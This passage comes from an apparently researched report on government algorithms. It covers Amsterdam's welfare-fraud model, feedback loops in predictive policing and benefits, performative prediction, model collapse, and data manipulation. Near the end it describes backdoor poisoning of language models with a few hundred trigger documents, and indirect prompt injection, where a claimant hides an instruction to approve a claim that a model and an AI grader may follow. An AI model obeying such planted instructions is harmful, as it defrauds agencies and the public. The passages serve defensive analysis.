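In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. These investigations can involve bank records and home visits, and the city hoped to carry out fewer of them while finding more applications with errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age.

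Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

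Whether a model looks biased depends on the measure. In one comparison that Lighthouse Reports published, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a change that narrows the gap on one measure will usually widen it on another.

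To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. In the next test on past applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for that.

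In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at picking applications with real problems. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. It had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

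The extra investigations happened because the score threshold suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the gap of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about three points. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, also a 22% difference, chance would be an unlikely explanation. In either case, success on applications from 2021 and 2022 did not guarantee success on new ones, so the city was right to check the same measures again.

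Stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said the city had decided to return to a process with its own biases. An agency that goes back to an earlier method should monitor it as closely as the one it abandoned.

### Retraining as a change of policy

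Retraining a model can move 5,130 prisoners across a legal boundary, just as rewriting a regulation can. An agency would expect questions about the new regulation, but most staff will see the retrained model only as a software update. Kuehnert and colleagues cite the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argue that AI systems bought from suppliers effectively "make policy". If an agency rents its model, a supplier's update could change the agency's decisions without anyone in government intending it.

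Parliament has decided who is eligible for a benefit, but the law doesn't settle which errors an agency should tolerate, so choosing a retrained model can be a policy decision even if the model makes fewer errors. The retrained model with 4,500 errors might make 3,600 false refusals and 900 wrong payments. It has a lower error rate than the old model, but it would refuse 600 more eligible people. There is still a good objection to treating every update as a policy decision, which is that a model that follows the law more closely is a repair, and a long consultation would leave people without money in the meantime. The PATTERN delay supports this objection.

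Tools that predict risk or select people for investigation require policy decisions even earlier. Someone has to decide whether a new arrest counts as reoffending or only a new conviction does, and how high a score should keep a prisoner from earning credit. At Justice Department meetings in 2022, outside experts and advocates urged the department to consider a narrower definition of reoffending based on convictions. The department published the attorney general's decision to move PATTERN's boundary, with reasons, so people could debate it. The original coding errors also affected who could earn credit, but nobody had chosen those effects.

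Before its pilot, Amsterdam consulted a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age. In March 2022 this council called for an end to the experiment, but the city continued. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked.

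A workable rule would let an agency release ordinary repairs quickly if it publishes a short note each time. The note should give the number of last year's claimants who would have received a different decision, the direction of the change, and the groups those claimants came from. A named official should decide, after public notice, whether to change the threshold, the outcome the system predicts, or the balance between false refusals and wrong payments. In an emergency, such as a court ruling that a rule is unlawful, the notice could follow the change.

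Agencies also have to keep these notices up to date. Amsterdam last changed its register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot. The entry marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

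## How systems reinforce errors when they learn from their own decisions

When the invented benefits agency retrains its system on last year's claims, most of the labels are the system's own decisions, so a feedback loop can start without anyone falsifying a record. The tribunal reversed only 300 of the 3,000 false refusals. The other 2,700 eligible claimants are still labelled ineligible, and the next model learns from them what an ineligible claimant looks like. The 2,000 wrong payments are labelled as correct.

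The same records also make the test of the new model misleading. They show only 300 errors, so the old system appears to be 99.7% accurate. A perfect model's decisions would differ from the records on 4,700 claims (the 2,700 false refusals and the 2,000 wrong payments). It would score only 95.3%, so staff who compared the two scores would keep the old system.

### When copied errors grow

A model that copied its labels exactly would repeat old errors without adding new ones. Errors grow when the model exaggerates a pattern in the labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that gives each photograph the most likely label labels all the women as nurses. If people post the photographs online with those labels, the next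 training set contains too many women labeled as nurses.

Something similar could happen to claimants with two part-time jobs. Half of the 1,200 whom the agency refused were eligible, but only 60 appealed and won, so the records show only 5% as eligible. If the next model can't distinguish the eligible claimants from the ineligible ones by their files, it will refuse all such claimants, including people in the same position as the 60 who won.

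A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the women as nurses would keep the proportion of women labelled as nurses steady. An agency can't award benefits at random, so it would have to send any claims the model would decide this way to an official.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far this kind of loop can go. Suppose a newly trained model is never more than *δ* more biased than its training data, and each round adds *m* labels from people and *k* from the model. The total added bias then never exceeds

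*δ* × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

If *δ* is 0.2 percentage points, the limit is 20 points when experts label 1,000 of each year's 100,000 claims and 2.5 points when they label 8,000. These figures are upper bounds, and they assume that the experts are right and that the mix of claims stays the same. Still, they are a reason to use expert decisions on randomly chosen claims for training as well as for measuring errors. Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign, because it improved while the bias grew in one of Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments.

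Campaigners alleged a loop of this sort in British visa decisions. BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reports that a Home Office tool rated applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove said the department used past decision rates to choose "suspect" nationalities. They said applicants from those countries received more scrutiny and more refusals, which then justified keeping the countries on the list. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account from the claimants' barristers, reports that the claimants argued this made the tool irrational in law.

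Suppose officials refuse 10% of applicants rated green and 20% of equally deserving applicants rated red, and the department lists any nationality with a refusal rate above 15%. A country listed by accident will stay on the list, because its applicants will be rated red and refused 20% of the time. The Home Office rejected the campaigners' description but agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, while the case was still running, so the feedback loop remains a plausible allegation.

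### An urn model of police patrols

In the visa example, officials decide every application, but police find many crimes only where they patrol. A system that learns from those crimes therefore gets no information about the places where it sends nobody. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

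This table shows four possible days, starting with three recorded crimes in A and two in B.

| Day | District patrolled | Crime found? | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | B | Yes | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 4 | A | Yes | 5 | 3 | 63% |

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. Ensign and colleagues showed that the split settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2, so A ends up with more than 80% of patrols in about 18% of runs, and B ends up with more than half in about 31%. If the urn starts with 300 and 200 balls, luck matters much less, and A's share nearly always ends between 56% and 64%.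 A long, lopsided record therefore keeps the patrols lopsided indefinitely.

When the crime rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, where a proportional split would be 48% and 52%. However, the proof applies to the very long run. A rough calculation suggests that moving from an even split to one that gives the higher-crime district 90% of patrols would take about ten billion times as many recorded crimes as the urn held at the start.

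The process is much faster when the system stops counting old crimes, as did PredPol, a widely used commercial program for predicting where crimes would occur. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball in their model a 1% chance of disappearing every day, using crime estimates for two districts of Oakland, California. A split proportional to crime would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the district with more crime. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending nearly all patrols there.

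Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crimes in proportion to how often they occur.

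The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls have different colours. Suppose police spend 900 days in A and 100 in B, and find a crime on 10% of days in each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's, leaving nine in each, which correctly shows that the rates are equal.

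A police force could filter the records this way before giving them to a supplier's program, without needing to see the code. When Ensign and colleagues did this in simulations of PredPol, its predictions were noisy but centred on the right split. The method needs an accurate record of how likely each patrol was, and it can't account for crimes in places that police never visit. It also wouldn't help the benefits agency with its 2,700 false labels, because dropping some refusals from the training data leaves the rest just as likely to be wrong.

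### Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland. For comparison, they estimated drug use across the city by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

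Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. The existing records produced this disparity without any feedback. To study feedback, they assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm's estimates then showed crime as increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

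The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol also didn't predict drug crime. HRDAG, a human rights research group, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the useful test because an independent survey existed. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG correctly pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live. However, the result does depend on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose and did not measure.

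A field trial in Los Angeles produced more reassuring results. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 small target areas. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the other days, but the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days.

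Arrests across whole divisions stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them, but those areas also had more reported crime. In two divisions, arrests per reported crime did not differ significantly, and in the third they fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

The trial used real officers and random assignment, so it gives much better evidence of what happens on an ordinary day than a simulation does. But it doesn't rule out a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that slowly built up in the crime records could have affected both. The trial also couldn't show whether the analysts' choices led to biased arrests, and it left out stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

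The results from the two cities are compatible, because drug crimes enter the records mainly when police look for them, while victims usually report burglaries. Brantingham and colleagues warned that pessimism might be warranted if a system used arrests or crimes where officers have more discretion. The doubling of arrests inside the target areas supports that warning, since a model trained on arrests would have learned from those arrests. A force that buys such a system should ask which records it learns from.

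### What newer simulations add

Older ways of assigning patrols can create loops too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The study used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days in the city under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

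PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the police presence in Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. Patrols based on hot spots maps became less evenly spread in six settings if the maps used a month of data and in three if they used a year. By the last day, the maps with a year of data were the most accurate in six settings. A short pilot could therefore favour a system that would do worse later.

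The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol used data on only serious assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used data on all crimes, they mostly shifted towards white ones. These simulations treat the city's database as a complete list of crimes and assume that patrols don't deter anyone, so they are a poor guide to what Baltimore's police should do. But they do show that a city can't assume its system will have the same bias as another city's.

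A loop can also start by chance. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term fairness of AI systems, describes how a brief rise in crime or a single bad prediction can bring extra police to an area, where they find more crime, which leads to more patrols. Using reported crimes as data doesn't fully prevent this kind of distortion. Semsar and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, in which models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

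### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police record but not how many occur. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and works out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data its predictions have affected.

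Suppose an employment service uses a model to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work within six months. Without the predictions, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would find work in that time. Caseworkers give more help to people with higher predicted chances. Each percentage point a prediction is above 50% raises the person's real chance by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.3 points. The service retrains the model on each round of results.

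| Model | Predicted, A | Actual, A | Predicted, B | Actual, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| Second | 63% | 63.9% | 37% | 36.1% |
| Third | 63.9% | 64.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Eventually | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

At this point retraining no longer changes the model, which is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Monitoring would show perfect predictions and no drift, even though the predictions have widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to 28.6.

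The 0.3 in this example measures how strongly the model affects outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call the general version sensitivity, or *ε*. If developers change the model's parameters by some amount, the resulting data may change by at most *ε* times that amount. The change in the data is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if both were piles of earth.

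Repeated retraining is certain to settle at a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*

The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model. A high value means that this model fits the data clearly better than similar models do. *β* measures how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ* ÷ *γ*. If this factor is 0.5, five rounds remove at least about 97% of the distance.

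Retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses. Most neural networks don't meet the condition on the loss function's curvature. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues showed that successive risk scores can end up alternating between two values. For example, a housing office might use a model to find tenants at risk of rent arrears and give them debt advice. The advice works, so the retrained model rates similar tenants as safe. The office stops advising them, they fall into arrears, and the next model rates them as risky again.

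Repeated retraining can settle on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when outcomes react only weakly to the model, and some further conditions hold, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss after accounting for the model's own effect on outcomes. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. They compared a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas sound right only because the same small group repeats them back. Their case is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

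Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that developers can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, no matter how the predictions affect those outcomes. He also showed that such predictions can be useless. For example, a model might give everyone a 50% chance, and officials might respond in a way that makes this true, even though the model does not distinguish between people.

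Even the lowest possible loss may be a bad goal for a public agency. In the employment example, the model with the smallest squared error would predict 75% for group A and 25% for group B. These predictions would be exaggerated, since only 67.5% of A would find work, but they would push the groups further apart and so make the results easier to predict. The agency would do better to give the extra help to people with poor prospects. If this affected results just as strongly in the opposite direction, the model would settle at 57.7% and 42.3%, and the gap would shrink to about 15 points. What caseworkers do with a prediction can matter more than how developers train the model.

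### Training on text that AI wrote

Language models can also learn from their own output, because AI-written text ends up in the data that developers use to train later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the decline that follows when each model learns only from the previous one's output. Rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose one ruling in 1,000 concerns a claimant who holds money for a relative. If a model writes 1,000 new rulings at the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions such a case. In that case, a model trained only on those rulings would have no example to learn from, and neither would later models trained the same way.

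Later researchers questioned whether developers would throw away the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapse when AI output replaces the original data, but not when it is added to that data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains the difference for standard statistical models. Training on the output of a model fitted to real data doubles the variance of the estimate. If developers keep all the data, the error stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original.

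*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and AI-generated data unless the AI-generated share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. That paper compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and finds the mixture worse, while the more optimistic papers examine whether errors grow without limit, so both findings can be true. *Position* (2025) adds that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse in some settings but isn't always necessary. A later review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026), still warns that even a small proportion of AI-generated data can cause collapse.

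These studies did not test benefit files or tribunal rulings, so applying them to government requires some guesswork. An agency like Nevada's, where AI drafts rulings and referees sign them, should keep its older human-written rulings and the evidence behind them. It should also mark which new rulings began as AI drafts and save each draft alongside the referee's changes. Taori and Hashimoto describe a similar precaution at Google, which began watermarking the output of its translation software so that it wouldn't train on its own translations.

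If the agency keeps old rulings and gives them too much weight, it could keep the law from changing, which is a particular concern for courts. To teach the model about new laws and circumstances, the agency would need people to write new rulings without a draft from the model in at least a share of cases.

AI-written case files need different protection. Suppose a claimant explains in an interview that a deposit belongs to her sister, and an AI-written summary leaves this out. An expert who later reads only the summary will agree with the decision to refuse her claim and label it correct. More human labels won't solve this, because the fact is no longer in the file. The agency has to keep the recording or the claimant's own statement, and the people who label cases for training need to work from that.

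## Deliberate manipulation of data and feedback

Anyone who can add to the records a system learns from can deliberately skew what it learns, and the damage they can do depends on their access. An applicant controls one file, while an organised campaign can send thousands of complaints. An official may be able to change a label or a threshold, and a supplier can tune its product to do well on a test. A stranger can post documents online that a developer later uses for training. The best-documented cases in government involve organised campaigns and an agency's own leaders, while the main evidence on poisoned language models comes from laboratory studies.

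### Applicants who adapt to the criteria

Students tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could therefore use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed, but the prediction would become unreliable if parents found out and filled their attics with books nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Strategic Classification* to explain gaming, by which they mean gaining an unintended advantage without being dishonest or breaking the rules. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a goal.

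They model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change some facts about themselves, but each change has a cost, so they make it only if acceptance is worth more to them. Jury wants to maximise

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

This is the probability that the published rule *f*, applied to the changed facts Δ(*x*), gives the right answer *h* for the original facts *x*. Jury moves first, so it should choose the rule that works best after Contestant has reacted to it.

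Suppose a school wants to admit the children who will do well, and these are the children whose families own more than 100 books. A place is worth 1,000 to every family, and a book costs 10. If the school requires 101 books, a family with only two can buy 99 more for 990 and get in. If the school requires 200, a family with 101 books will buy 99 more, but a family with 100 would have to spend 1,000 and gain nothing. The school then admits exactly the children it wants, even though every family knows the rule.

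Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. With more complicated costs, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule, one that small changes would not improve. In practice, a rough answer may be enough. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of the spammers' costs were inaccurate.

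The stricter rule harms honest people. A family with 101 books already deserved a place, but must now spend 990 on books it doesn't need, or lose the place if it can't afford them. Similarly, if a benefits agency responded to forged payslips by demanding more documents from everyone, some forgers would give up, but so would eligible people who have lost their paperwork.

In this game, Contestant's changes never alter the right answer, but in real life they sometimes do. A jobseeker who takes a course to improve his score from a model may become more employable. A claimant who reads that the agency wants three months of payslips and sends them makes her file more accurate. Among the Canadian visa applicants who compared bank balances online, someone who had saved for a year could show the same balance as someone who had borrowed the money for a week. An agency should ask whether a change affects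 the fact that matters under the law or only makes the file look better. Where possible, it should choose evidence that is easier to produce honestly than to fake.

The agency can also make cheating riskier through audits, which *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies as the missing lever. Suppose a claimant could dishonestly obtain 500 a month for six months, a total of 3,000. If the agency thoroughly checks one payment in ten and recovers the money plus a penalty, the claimant's expected loss is 0.1 × (3,000 + penalty). The penalty would have to exceed 27,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. With a penalty of four times the overpayment, the highest that Michigan charged under MiDAS, the agency would have to check more than one payment in five. MiDAS also imposed such penalties on thousands of people who had made honest mistakes, so more frequent checks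 are a safer deterrent than harsher penalties.

### Campaigns that flood a channel

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. More than 22 million comments arrived during the process. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of them, although investigators found no evidence that the companies paying for it knew of the fraud. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

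Schneier on Security (2021) warned that investigators had detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce huge numbers of comments that seem genuine. Language models can now easily give each fake comment its own wording and personal story, so searching for repeated text now offers little defence.

Inflating a count may not require fake comments. Until September 2026, users who attached a file to a comment on the federal website Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the public total. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true number was a little over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed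 the question on 4 September.

A false comment count should affect the news coverage more than the rule itself. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. An argument in a fake comment can still be sound, but staff may miss it among 18 million other comments.

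Complaints about a decision system are more vulnerable because agencies often decide what to investigate by how many complaints each problem gets. Suppose the benefits agency receives 2,000 complaints a year, of which 60 (3%) concern the faulty rule on two part-time jobs. If a campaign sends 20,000 machine-written complaints about something else, that share falls to 0.3%, and the real fault drops down the agency's list of priorities. Accepting only complaints that match a real claim number would stop most outsiders, but it would also exclude people who gave up before they finished applying.

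### The altered immigration risk tool

In the most serious documented case, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its own tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, which it uses to help decide whether to detain people it has arrested. The tool scores each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then makes a recommendation. An officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

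In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed how ICE changed the tool it used to make detention recommendations. At first the tool could recommend release, detention with the chance of bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor.

| Date | Main change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Rated some people medium risk who had been low risk | To match ICE's priorities and supervisors' decisions |
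| February 2015 | Stopped recommending bond | New enforcement priorities |
| June 2017 | Stopped recommending release | An executive order on immigration enforcement |

In 2014 ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from four points to three. A traffic offence in the previous five years was worth two points, so someone with two such offences moved from low to medium risk. ICE also raised the score for drug possession. Evans and Koulish found that ICE made these changes because supervisors kept overriding the tool to detain people with criminal records, not because people rated low risk had committed new crimes after release. An internal memo predicted that the changes would reduce overrides. ICE had in effect treated overrides as correct answers, so a lower override rate would not have shown that the tool measured risk any better.

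The 2015 version gave 14 points for flight risk to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014, and nine points were enough for the highest category. Living with close family took off only one point. At the same time, ICE corrected a real fault by no longer counting most traffic offences as a danger to the public.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change by comparing decisions before and after it took effect on 5 June. The new version of the risk assessment referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The share of people released, including on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

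Human review did little to counteract the change. Before June 2017, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Afterwards they followed the detention recommendations nearly as often as before, even though the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone. Hausman notes that ICE officers answer to their supervisors, unlike the independent judges who set bail in criminal cases. He could not separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores.

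In New York the fall was much steeper. ICE's office there released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017 and 3% in the following two years, according to a legal complaint reported in Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). ICE disputed the allegations and denied having a no-release policy. The change to the software can't explain the whole fall. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found that New York officers had begun to depart from the software's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the change. A 2022 settlement required ICE to consider release in every covered case. A federal judge has since ordered the agency to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement from lawyers for the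 plaintiffs.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it removed the release recommendation in 2017 to align ICE's processes with the president's executive order, as ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports. An elected government can choose stricter enforcement, and the order was public. But when the law did not require detention, regulations called for a case-by-case decision based on danger and flight risk. After June 2017, the tool could not recommend release, however low a person's risk score was. ICE had changed its detention policy by altering a tool that still appeared to measure risk. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes.

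### Suppliers who know the test

A supplier has a commercial reason to do well on whatever test decides its contract. Nevada requires nine in ten AI-drafted unemployment rulings to be correct, but this would be a much weaker safeguard if the supplier could predict which rulings state workers would check.

Suppose the benefits agency tests a new system, which makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 old claims that the supplier has already seen and 50 on 1,000 fresh claims. The gap is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is too large to be chance. It suggests that the supplier tuned the system to the old claims.

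A test can also lose its value without cheating. If a supplier submits 20 versions that are each wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically show an error rate of about 3.7% on a test of 1,000 claims through luck. The agency should limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or fail until the end, and confirm the winner on claims it has not used before. The test is worth keeping secret because experts would have to decide another 1,000 claims to replace it if it leaked.

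### Poisoned labels and training documents

The benefits agency's appeals are an easy target for data poisoning. The tribunal normally reverses 300 false refusals a year. Suppose a fraud ring uses forged employer letters to win another 100 appeals for ineligible people. Those cases are only 0.1% of the agency's 100,000 decisions, but they are a quarter of the 400 reversals. If developers retrain the system mainly on reversals, because these are the cases it apparently got wrong, the fraudulent appeals will strongly influence what it learns.

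The damage also depends on how similar the false cases are. If all 100 forged letters name the same kind of casual employer, and only five genuine reversals involve that kind, then 95% of the corrections about such employers are false. The next version may start paying other ineligible people who submit similar letters. The AI Act's security duties focus on unauthorised outsiders, but members of this ring would be using the ordinary appeals process.

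Language models face a related threat because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

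The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An ordinary test would probably miss the backdoor because it wouldn't contain the trigger.

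The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. An agency that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own rulings therefore can't assume that a large archive will dilute the effect of a few hundred poisoned files.

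These experiments do not show that an attacker could make a model approve a particular group of claimants. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In one of their experiments, extra training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Their largest model was small compared with today's leading ones. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data and later place the trigger in a case file, and the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on a government system or any other.

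### Instructions hidden in documents

An applicant may be able to influence a language model without altering its training data. The model receives both the agency's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, and it may treat part of a document as an instruction. Someone could therefore submit a document containing an instruction to approve the claim, perhaps in a form that a human reader wouldn't notice. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

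Such an attack immediately affects one claim and leaves the model unchanged. But if the agency records the approval as a correct decision, the next version of the model may learn from it. An AI grader that reads the same document may also follow the hidden instruction, in which case both systems would give the same wrong answer.

The safest approach is to limit what the model can do after it reads a document. It might copy the employer's name, the dates and the wages into fixed fields, and separate software would then apply the income rules and compare the wages with tax records. If the model followed an instruction planted in the document, it could only put false figures in those fields, where another check might catch them. But fixed fields have no room for explanations, such as a claimant's statement that a deposit belongs to her sister. The agency should send files with such explanations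 to an official, who should see all the text that the model received.

### Defences and what they cost

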